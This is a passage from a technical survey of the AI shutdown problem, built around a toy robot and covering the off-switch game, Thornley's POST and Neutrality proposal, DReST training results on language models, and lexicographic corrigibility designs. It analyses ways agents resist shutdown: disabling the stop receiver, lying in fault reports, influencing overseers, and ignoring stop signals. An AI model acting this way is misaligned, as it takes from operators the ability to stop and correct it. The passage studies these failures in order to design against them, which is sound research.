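They also prove a weaker result for an idealized, uncomputable agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. Its average shortfall from the best uninterrupted behavior approaches zero. It is unclear whether every learning algorithm can have such a guarantee. One open case is policy search, which adjusts a policy directly.

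The results for Q-learning and Sarsa do not cover the small robot, because they assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, and a robot with a flat battery can't get anywhere. The proofs also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which would include driving away from the charger on its last unit of charge. The idealized agent doesn't need these assumptions, but its guarantee compares it only with the best behavior possible after the same history. A robot that ran its battery flat while exploring would meet this guarantee from then on, since no policy could do any better.

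The guarantees also allow some presses of the stop button to have no effect, because interruptions that always succeeded could keep the agent from exploring enough. For the idealized agent, the chance that a press works at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, a press after a million steps would still have about a 7 percent chance of failing. The schedules for Q-learning can make failures much rarer, but any failure violates the stopping requirement.

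Even a successful learner would not repair its receiver. It acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so a repair would take a step away from its work and gain it nothing. Arbital adds that the analysis assumes an agent that cannot modify itself. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's stop every night at 2 a.m. A self-maintaining robot should prepare for such a stop, for example by finishing its task and parking at the charger, but an agent that ignores future interruptions has no reason to.

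### Deferring to an operator who knows more

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives a robot a reason to keep its off switch working. The robot's goal is to maximize the operator's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the operator decide whether to stop it.

Suppose the small robot is about to carry a load down a corridor. The job is worth 10 to the operator if the floor is dry and −5 if it is freshly waxed, and only the operator knows which. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the floor being dry. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to an operator who always decides correctly, it does the job only when the floor is dry, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

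Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such an operator is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so even a robot that is almost sure the floor is dry does slightly better by asking.

Unlike a compensated robot, this one has a reason to repair its receiver. Its expected value is 6 with a working receiver and 4 without one, so it would make any repair that reduced that value by less than 2. It also has a reason to recharge, because a flat battery prevents good jobs as well as bad ones. A one in five chance of a breakdown, unrelated to the state of the floor, would reduce the 6 to 4.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same distinction between a press by a human, which carries information about what the human wants, and a random failure such as a lightning strike. The robot can therefore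 guard against breakdowns and still prefer to allow an authorized shutdown.

However, the robot maintains itself only if it expects its work to be useful. If the floor were dry with probability only 0.2, acting would be worth −2 and deferring to a perfect operator would be worth 2. But if the operator gave the wrong answer more than a third of the time, deferring would be worth less than 0 and the robot would switch itself off.

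### Operators who make mistakes

If the operator gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whatever the state of the floor, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 5 = 6 − 8e

At e = 0.25 this equals 4, the value of acting at once. Above that error rate, the robot does better by bypassing the operator, and it would disable its receiver if it could do so with little loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some operators should not have the final say. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

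Real operators may be less likely to err when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the operator approve an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β makes decisions more random. With β = 5, the operator would wrongly stop 12 percent of the good jobs and wrongly approve 27 percent of the bad ones. Deferring would be worth about 4.7, so the robot would still defer. With β = 10, deferring would be worth about 3.6, and the robot would no longer defer.

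*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of errors. It shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the operator's chance of deciding correctly in each case. For the corridor job, if the operator wrongly stops a fraction r of the good jobs and wrongly approves a fraction s of the bad ones, deferring is worth 6 − 6r − 2s.

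Wrongful stops therefore count three times as much as wrongful approvals. If the operator approved everything, deferring would still be worth 4, no worse than acting at once. But if the operator never approved a bad job and stopped more than a third of the good ones, the robot would no longer defer. So a cautious operator, who presses the button whenever in doubt, is more likely to lose control of the robot than a careless operator.

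### Limits of deference

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) distinguishes wanting to hear the operator's decision from obeying it. Suppose the corridor operator, who errs 30 percent of the time, says stop. The robot's probability that the floor is dry becomes 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39, so carrying on is worth about 0.9 and stopping is worth 0. If the robot can still choose, it ignores the order. It fails the ranking requirement whenever it expects that continuing will serve the operator better than stopping.

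Neth also questions whether agents will always want to learn. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that getting free information before a decision cannot lower an agent's expected utility. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent may avoid information that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to worst cases or allows for mistakes in its own updating. Such mistakes seem hard to rule out, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

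*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the human lacks some of the AI's information, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, the small robot might have seen that the wax has dried, while the operator, who hasn't, would reasonably stop it. Allowing limited communication between them can make the AI defer less.

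The robot's starting beliefs matter too. The more confident it is that the job is good, the smaller the error rate at which it stops deferring:

| Robot's probability that the job is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect operator | Error rate at which deference ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 9 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 9.85 | 9.9 | 0.5% |

With an operator who errs 10 percent of the time, a robot with a starting belief of 0.6 defers and one with a starting belief of 0.9 does not, even if the floor is equally likely to be waxed in both cases. In a similar example from Neth, an assistant that is 90 percent sure its owner will like a hotel stops deferring at an error rate of about 1.2 percent. Neth argues that specifying the right starting beliefs may be just as hard as specifying the right goal, which the game was supposed to spare designers from doing. Ryan Carey,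 cited in *The Veto Variable*, similarly found that an agent with wrong beliefs about human values or rationality can resist correction.

A mistake in how the agent learns what people want would be harder still to correct. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximize people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain how. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off.

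The table also suggests that deference will weaken as the robot gains experience. A robot that has crossed the corridor hundreds of times may become 99 percent sure of the floor, and would then stop deferring to an operator who errs once in a hundred decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze only a single decision in which the operator is the robot's sole source of information. They note that a robot with other sources may do better to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A designer could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but they found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

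## Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

A robot that defers to its operator stops only while it trusts the operator's judgment, and a compensated robot stops only because a payment exactly matches what it loses. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent with no preference about how long it runs. The proposal drops the Completeness condition from Thornley's earlier work, so the agent can lack a preference without being exactly indifferent. It asks for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

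- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before shutdown. If the small robot satisfied POST, it could prefer a ten-step trajectory with five steps of work to a ten-step trajectory with four. But it would have no preference between either of these and a twenty-step trajectory, however much work the longer one contained.

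### Preferences with gaps

"Preference" here describes only behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. In Thornley's example, someone picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as two flavors with different utilities.

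Enough raisins in the mint would make this person prefer pistachio. But a POST agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, however much either one is improved or worsened, so the designer doesn't need to match the value of stopping to the value of continuing.

Such gaps could be unstable. An agent might trade mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, which is worse than what it started with. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves in ways that complete them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) argues that the gaps don't force an agent into strategies that are worse whatever happens. Thornley adds that an agent can avoid bad sequences of trades by making a plan and sticking to it. This shows that a capable agent could keep its gaps, but not that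 it would. This concern doesn't apply to the small robot, because it can't rewrite its own preferences.

### From POST to accepting shutdown

An agent in the real world usually chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories, rather than between definite trajectories. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to the same set of trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities differ greatly. POST and three further conditions imply that an agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. One of these conditions is that the agent's preferences never run in a circle.

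The next step uses a condition about paying for things that don't matter to the agent. Suppose an ice cream seller spins a wheel to choose your flavor, and you have no preference among the flavors on it. You wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. In general, an agent that lacks a preference between some outcomes will not pay to shift probability among them. Applied to lengths, this gives Neutrality:

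- If two lotteries are same-length, and the agent finds X at least as good as Y given each possible length and better given at least one, it always chooses X.

Thornley illustrates Neutrality with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and then probably stops. If it resists, it makes none at first but probably survives to make 2 at the next step.

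| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing it yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the two options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than none if shutdown comes early, and 3 rather than 2 if it comes late, so the neutral agent allows it. Resisting has the higher average only because it makes late shutdown more likely, and the neutral agent gives that no weight.

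This reasoning applies whenever each way of resisting shutdown has an alternative that allows shutdown and is at least as good for every length of run and better for at least one. Thornley also assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one, so it never resists shutdown in these situations. Thornley expects nearly all situations to be like this, because resisting takes time and energy that the agent could otherwise use for its goals.

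In the small robot example, the robot that maximized its expected reward at a discount factor of 0.95 disabled its receiver. If the robot is stopped after five steps, it gets a discounted reward of 4.5 by leaving the receiver alone and 3.5 by using the first step to disable it. If it is never stopped, it gets 20 and 19. A neutral robot leaves the receiver alone because doing so gives more reward in both cases.

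Whether a POST agent leaves its receiver alone depends on how it models its situation. In the earlier calculation, disabling the receiver was certain to block every later press, and a robot that left it alone was certain to be stopped eventually. Disabling it therefore led only to an endless run, and leaving it alone led only to finite ones. These are not same-length lotteries, so a POST agent would choose between them at random and would sometimes disable its receiver.

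Thornley answers that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero, because ordinary updating on evidence could never raise it again. This is reasonable to expect of a capable agent, but the designer of a simple controller has to deliberately include a small probability that disabling the receiver fails and another that the operator never presses the button.

### Weighing one length against another

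Neutrality does not determine which option an agent should choose when one is better if it is shut down early and the other is better if it is shut down late. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running.

Neutrality+ settles such cases. Suppose the agent's preferences among lotteries of a single length l fit a utility function u_l, and let X_l be what lottery X gives on the condition that the length is l. For same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

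Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

where each sum runs over the possible lengths. An ordinary expected utility calculation would multiply each term by the probability of that length, which the agent's own choice can affect. Neutrality+ leaves out those probabilities. With a dollar counting equally in both lives, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

The utility functions for different run lengths need a common scale. Thornley proposes setting it by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable pairs of lotteries, such as an even chance of an extra dollar in a short life and an even chance of an extra dollar in a long one. The designer can also make a dollar count for less at some lengths than at others. The agent then acts as though each length had a fixed probability that it could not change, though its actual beliefs can remain accurate.

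Thornley counts it as an advantage over utility indifference that the agent need not act as if shutdown will never come. But the scale does not change when the agent learns more about when it will be shut down. If the chance of early shutdown in the investment example rose to 99 percent, taking the money now would be worth $1 on average and investing 3 cents, yet the agent would still invest. Similarly, a robot due to be retired tomorrow could still fit new tires today, unless its designer had built a response to retirement notices into its goal.

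### Recklessness

Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents will be reckless, much as someone certain that nothing they did could affect their chance of dying might take up dangerous hobbies. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. It has a 99 percent chance of running for another step and earning $100 more if it works, but only a 1 percent chance if it steals. Working therefore earns $100 on average, and stealing earns $3. A neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns more whether shutdown comes early ($2 instead of $1) or late ($102 instead of $101).

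Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike theft. If the retrained agent treats stealing as worth $0 instead of $2, it works instead of stealing. The designers get many attempts at making the agent useful, provided they make it neutral the first time.

Stopping the agent and penalizing what it did works best when the harm is visible and limited. For example, the small robot might take a shortcut through a room full of sleeping patients to save one step, even though it knew the operator would stop it for doing so. The operator could stop it and add a penalty for entering the room. But some reckless acts could do lasting damage before anyone stopped the agent.

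The robot in the patients' room also makes its own shutdown more likely, though it doesn't act for that purpose. It meets the non-influence requirement as worded, but that may not reassure an operator who has to keep stopping it.

### Does a flat battery end the trajectory?

Neutrality could stop a robot from maintaining itself. Suppose a trajectory ends whenever the robot stops working, whether from an order or a flat battery. The robot starts at the charger with a full battery and can either follow its usual twelve-step circuit or drive to cell 3 and work until the battery is flat. After any given number of steps, the robot that never turns back has done at least as much work as the one that recharges, and its lead is larger if the battery lasts longer than the meter indicated. The advantage of recharging is that the robot runs longer, but a neutral robot ignores this, so it runs its battery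 flat.

Thornley avoids this by defining shutdown as the agent receiving a specific signal to shut itself down. In the example, a trash-collecting robot can cross a busy road at once or wait for a gap, and the shutdown signal will arrive at step 5 whichever it chooses. Crossing at once gives it an even chance of earning 4 or being hit by a car and earning 0, which is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 3. Both choices lead to trajectories of the same length, because the signal arrives at the same time even if the robot is lying broken in the road. The robot can therefore prefer to wait. If no signal ever arrives, that counts as one more possible length.

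On this definition, a flat battery is a stretch of a trajectory in which the robot earns nothing, so the robot can have a reason to avoid it. POST allows self-maintenance but doesn't guarantee it, because the strength of that reason depends on the goal and on the weights the designer gives to different trajectory lengths. At a discount factor of 0.99, with weights that match a 1 percent chance of a stop per step, repeating the circuit is worth 12.9 and letting the battery run flat is worth 6.2. With weights that match a 10 percent chance, the values are 2.5 and 3.6. The robot recharges if the weights match a chance below about 4 percent, however often the operator actually presses the button.

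A breakdown is harder to distinguish from a shutdown in hardware. The small robot's receiver presumably runs on the same battery as its motors, so a robot with a flat battery can't receive a signal. Running flat then changes the length of the trajectory after all.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a technician is on duty who immediately returns any flat robot to the charger with a full battery, and that otherwise nobody comes. A robot that always works until its battery is flat can receive a stop signal at step 55 only if the technician is there. If it is stopped at that step, it will have done 37 steps of work, compared with 15 for a robot that recharges. But its average over all cases by step 55 is 7.3, because in 99 cases out of 100 it stops for good after seven steps of work.

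If the stop signal arrives at any particular step, letting the battery run flat is at least as good for the robot as recharging. It is worse only if the signal never arrives. If the designer chose weights as though a stop were sure to come eventually, that case has zero weight, and the robot lets its battery run flat.

A separate battery for the receiver would solve this, but the neutral robot has no reason to charge it if charging takes a step away from work, because the charge affects only whether a stop arrives. For the same reason, it would not repair a corroded receiver. For each possible run length, the repair would use up a step and gain the robot nothing. Thornley criticizes utility indifference for giving agents no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. A neutral agent does somewhat better because it has a reason to prepare for an orderly stop if its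 goal counts harm done while stopping, but it still has no incentive to repair the receiver.

The definition also doesn't make the robot obey a signal once it has arrived. POST permits a preference between a life in which the robot stops at step 5 and one in which it receives the same signal but keeps working, because the two lives have the same length. A robot that valued later work would ignore the signal. This doesn't matter for the small robot, because the button cuts its power. For other agents, the designer would have to exclude everything after the signal from the goal or make the agent obey in some other way.

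Finally, the definition of shutdown has to cover every way an authorized person might stop the robot. Suppose the remote breaks and the operator walks over to take out the battery. No signal is involved, so under the definition this is a breakdown, like being hit by a car. Given that no signal ever arrives, staying put is worth 1 and driving away, which takes one step, is worth 19, so the robot drives away. The designer can add battery removal by the operator to the list of shutdowns, as with the list of authorized "off" states in the viability kernel, but the robot may resist any method left off the list.

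### When a neutral agent can still resist

Thornley describes two main kinds of situation in which an agent may be able to resist shutdown without giving anything up. In the first, the agent resists by accident. For example, an agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The small robot might do its work behind a metal cabinet that blocks the radio signal. Neither agent would go out of its way to prevent shutdown, so several independent means of shutdown should be enough to prevent accidental resistance.

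In the second case, the agent treats the length of its life as evidence. Suppose that successfully resisting shutdown would show the paperclip agent that it was more powerful than it had thought, and so lead it to expect to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. If its life is short, it still does better by allowing shutdown, which yields 1 paperclip rather than none. If its life is long, it does better by resisting, which yields 10 rather than 3. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, but Neutrality+ favors resisting if a paperclip counts equally at both lengths, because resisting yields a total of 10 across the two lengths and allowing shutdown yields 4.

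Thornley expects such an agent to resist only feebly, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In the example, the feeble attempt yields 11 paperclips if the agent has a long life, and raises the chance of a long life only from 0.1 to 0.1001. Thornley also argues that surviving without resistance would be good news for the agent, since it would suggest that people approve of what it is doing. These replies are plausible, but they are predictions about what agents will believe and do not follow from POST.

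The technician case is a more ordinary example of the same thing. The robot only has to treat a late signal as evidence that someone rescued it, without learning anything about its own power.

Neutral agents can also "manage the news", as compensated agents do. In Thornley's example, an agent can build a helper before a coin toss that will resist shutdown only if the toss promises a large later gain. If the agent has a long life, the gain is then more likely, which raises the expected total for a long life from $2.50 to about $3.33. The helper changes nothing if the agent has a short life. A neutral agent builds the helper if it is free. Under Neutrality+, the agent won't build it for $1 but would pay up to about 42 cents. Thornley argues that such commitments will usually be expensive, and that an agent unwilling to pay for secrecy will make them openly enough for people to notice.

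Some ways of influencing a shutdown take no extra effort. The robot with a cracked battery casing could report "casing cracked" or "casing sound" with equal ease. The false report prevents a stop, but for any given running time, both reports lead to the same amount of work. A neutral robot would choose between them at random and so would sometimes lie.

With POST, a much smaller penalty is enough. Thornley points out that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting gives the agent a reason not to resist. If the designer subtracts 0.01 for a false report, the neutral robot always tells the truth, because running longer can't make up for the loss. The ordinary reward maximizer needed a penalty of more than 12.1 to leave its receiver alone, and the required penalty rose with the value of its work.

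### Training with a discount on repeated lengths

An ordinary reward function usually trains an agent to settle on one length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that encourages it to vary its choice, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

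λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The last term, m, is the most the agent could collect in a round of that length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short round earn as much as a perfect long one before the discount.

Suppose λ is 0.8, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, the multiplier is 0.8 for another short life and 1.25 for a long one. The agent can't deliberately alternate because it doesn't know which round it is in, so the best it can do is choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes this reward over more than one round has the highest possible scores on two measures:

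- Usefulness is the average share of available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a life of the length it chose.
- Neutrality, as a score, is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents trained this way behave similarly in games they have not seen. Neural network agents moved around grids collecting coins, and each grid had a button that delayed the end of the game. The researchers trained the agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward for coins.

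| Training | Usefulness in new grids | Neutrality in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were also more useful than the ordinary-reward agents in new grids, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary-reward agents did better in the grids they had trained on, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helps prevent an agent from memorizing its training grids. The team also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game, and it scored 1.000 for usefulness and 0.966 for neutrality.

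An agent that chooses at random between lengths may still give up reward to run longer, and so may still resist shutdown. In a first test of this, the language model could influence a human overseer to raise its expected reward overall, but doing so lowered its expected reward given each length. A model with ordinary training influenced the overseer in 91 percent of cases and the DReST model in 47 percent, whereas a neutral agent would never do so.

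The same team later ran a larger test on two other models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of 500 prompts included an option that made a longer run more likely. Choosing it raised the expected score overall but lowered the score for a run of any given length. Training had included no choices of this kind. DReST training cut Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely choice fell from 59 percent to about 1 percent for Qwen, and from 53 percent to zero for Llama.

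This is good evidence that training on lengths carries over to gambles about lengths. But a model that acted on these probabilities would still try to influence its shutdown in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better given each length and Neutrality required it. This suggests that it had partly learned a simpler rule against influencing the shutdown time.

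None of the games required the agent to maintain itself, and a trajectory's length was the time at which the game ended. If a designer trained the small robot this way and ended each round when the battery went flat, DReST would reward the robot for letting its battery run flat in some rounds and recharging in others. To avoid this, the designer would have to continue each round after the battery went flat, without reward, until a stop signal arrived.

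### The cost of ignoring a longer life

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents give up too much, arguing that a neutral agent reasons about its own length of life the way a tax dodger might reason about jail. The tax dodger thinks that he will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes, but he ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In one example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it to five and gives the agent time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a DReST agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins the longer game contains, so the loss has no upper limit.

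The usefulness score does not reflect this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same length. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because scoring total coins would reward a preference for longer lives, and they think agents with that preference are liable to resist shutdown.

Thornley discusses a case much like the tax dodger's, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Refusing is a mistake if you would rather pay and keep your windshield than save the money and lose it. A POST agent has no such preference between a longer run and a shorter one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but it doesn't help an operator who wants the extra coins.

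Another reply is that real-world agents choose between lotteries, so they would not choose at random whether to run longer. But Neutrality then requires them never to give up work at a given run length for a better chance of running longer, which can be worse for the operator. Suppose the small robot can work at every step, and the operator will switch it off after 12 steps unless it spends one step confirming that it should stay on for 120. Confirming would almost certainly increase its steps of work from 12 to 119. But at either run length, confirming leaves the robot one fewer step for work, so it doesn't confirm.

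Thornley's more practical reply is that neutral agents can still make long-term investments, as in the choice between $1 now and $3 later. A self-maintaining robot's largest gains from longer operation come from recharging and repairs, which it can pursue if breakdowns don't count as shutdowns. It gives up only the gains from influencing when an order to stop arrives. The operator would want it to give up some of these, such as the extra work it could do with its receiver disabled. Giving up others is a real loss, as with the confirmation step or the $100 that the thief would have earned by working honestly. The operator can avoid the first loss by leaving the robot on by default, so that it never has to ask for confirmation.

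## Ranking shutdown above the task

A neutral agent ignores how long it runs, so it has no reason to make repairs whose only benefit is to let a stop order through. Another approach is to rank accepting shutdown above everything else the agent wants. Under lexicographic priority, named after the way dictionaries order words, the agent compares its options on its most important goal first. It considers a lower goal only when the options tie on every higher one, so no gain on a lower goal makes up for any loss on a higher one.

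### Why a large weight is not enough

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers an agent that gets a bonus for stopping if someone has ordered a shutdown and for staying on otherwise. If ignoring an order lets the agent finish one task worth 10, a bonus of 11 is enough to make it stop. If it could finish a hundred such tasks, the bonus would have to exceed 1,000, and the designer can't know the number of tasks in advance. An infinite bonus would fail too, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so an obedient agent would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

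One way to rank shutdown above the task is to score obedience and work separately and compare obedience first. If outcomes are written as (obedience, work), then (1, 3) ranks above (0, 1,000), and (1, 5) ranks above (1, 3). Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of gains in work adds up to a gain in obedience.

If the value of work were capped, a finite bonus for obeying would be enough when outcomes are certain, but not when they are risky. Suppose the small robot gets a bonus of 1,000 for obeying a stop order, and working behind a metal cabinet gains it 2 more but adds a 0.1 percent chance that it misses the order. The risk lowers its expected bonus by only 1, so it works behind the cabinet. A robot that gave obeying strict priority would refuse to work there, however small the added risk.

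Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe agent also needs uncertainty and a way to represent incomplete preferences. In their version of the off-switch game, an agent that is certain what a person wants never gains by deferring to that person if they sometimes make mistakes. The incomplete preferences are the person's, not the agent's own as in POST. For example, an operator choosing a robot's route may be torn between a fast, noisy one and a slow, quiet one, and choose differently on different days. If the robot's training forces the operator to pick one every time, the reversals look like mistakes, and a robot without uncertainty would stop deferring. Letting the operator answer that neither route is better avoids this.

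They also advise designers to build in the priority on obedience rather than train it from examples. If the training data don't record whether anyone had ordered a shutdown, the agent will learn to prefer whichever state people chose more often, on or off, regardless of its orders.

An agent that gives obedience strict priority can still influence whether the order comes. If the robot with a cracked casing tells the truth, the operator stops it and the outcome is (1, 0). If it lies, no order comes and the outcome is (1, 20). The two outcomes tie on obedience, so the robot lies because that scores higher on the task. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an agent may accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

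### Five goals in order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, gives truthfulness a rank of its own. The agent can disable its off switch and act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Five separate utility functions, called heads, score each round:

| Rank | Head | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
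| 2 | Access to the switch | Minus any change in the chance that the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in a list of other measures |
| 5 | Task | The value of the outcome, between −B and B |

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores. The weights α₁ to α₅ must decrease from each rank to the next and satisfy

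α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the smallest impact penalty that can occur. With B = 10 and c = 0.1, the weights 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 are enough. Finite weights can imitate a strict order here because every score has a limit and, on the heads that matter for the proof, violations can't be arbitrarily small. If c were 0.001, the fourth weight would have to exceed 20,000.

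Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and only then pursues the task. To prove this, Nayebi replaces each violation with a permitted action and shows that the weighted sum rises. The proof assumes nothing about the operator's judgment, so unlike the robot in the off-switch game, Nayebi's agent would wait even for an operator who was usually wrong.

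Waiting for approval can conflict with self-maintenance. If the small robot is at cell 3 with 4 units and the operator is asleep, it has to go home at once, but the top head penalizes it for leaving without permission. In the game, someone always answers. A robot that works unattended would need standing permission for routine actions, and deference would have to be redefined as obeying orders to stop.

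The switch head also discourages repairs, because it penalizes fixing a broken receiver as much as breaking a working one. Whether it penalizes routine servicing depends on the version of the paper. The 2025 version compares the switch before and after the agent's move, so letting the receiver corrode counts as a change. The February 2026 version compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it penalizes servicing a receiver that would otherwise have corroded. A head that penalized only a broken switch would allow both servicing and repair.

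### Patience and tampering

Over many rounds, the deference head can itself give a robot a reason to stay on. Suppose waiting for approval earns 1 per step, being off earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the switch is certain to be pressed at the end of this step, a robot that waits gets 1 and is then off. If it disables the switch, it loses 1 now but can earn 1 for waiting at every later step, for a discounted total of 18. The robot would therefore disable the switch so that it could keep earning the reward for deferring.

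Nayebi's theorem for many rounds rules this out by requiring the loss from any violation to exceed everything the agent could gain afterwards. According to Nayebi, the weights alone can ensure this only for discount factors below 1/2, or below 1/3 at best once the low-impact head is included. The true limit appears to be below 1/9, because the three higher weights must all exceed the fourth, and they add to the possible later gains. More patient agents also need limits on their rewards. A commenter on Nayebi's forum post *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* similarly thought the challenge would be getting a real AI to be short-sighted enough about the top four heads.

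A simpler remedy is to score only violations. A robot that defers and one that has been stopped would then both get 0, and one that disables the switch would always score lower.

The theorem also gives an upper bound on the chance of failure when the heads are learned imperfectly or the agent plans badly. But this bound grows with the length of the run, because a discounted sum gives late violations little weight. For 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.95, the bound multiplies the error by about 3,200.

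The same commenter wanted the core of the design to include a ban on killing everyone. The reply was that the low-impact head could include the ban. That would rank the ban fourth, below truthfulness, which the commenter thought was rather low.

All these guarantees assume that nobody changes the five heads. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. For any program, one could build an agent that runs it, does nothing else while the program runs, and disables its own off switch if the program finishes. A perfect checker for agents could then determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general.

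This does not rule out verifying a particular agent or a restricted class of agents. The small robot has finitely many states, so the kernel algorithm can check its behavior over an endless run. Nayebi also shows that the question becomes decidable for any agent if the checker looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, and that the check can give its verdict without revealing the agent's code.

Nayebi says that this check is fast if random sampling is allowed. That claim seems too strong if "safe" means that the chance of a violation is exactly zero. A modified agent might guess a long password at random and misbehave only if the guess is right, and sampling would almost never catch it. Even a violation that occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs on average has a 90 percent chance of going undetected in a thousand trials.

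### The cost of a perfect switch

If the top goal is to maximize the chance that the switch works, the agent may never get to its task. Suppose the small robot can use a step to inspect its receiver, and each inspection halves the chance of an undetected fault. If the chance starts at 1 in 1,000, ten inspections reduce it to about 1 in a million and twenty to about 1 in a billion. The chance never reaches zero, so a robot that ranks shutdown strictly above its task keeps inspecting forever, stopping only to recharge.

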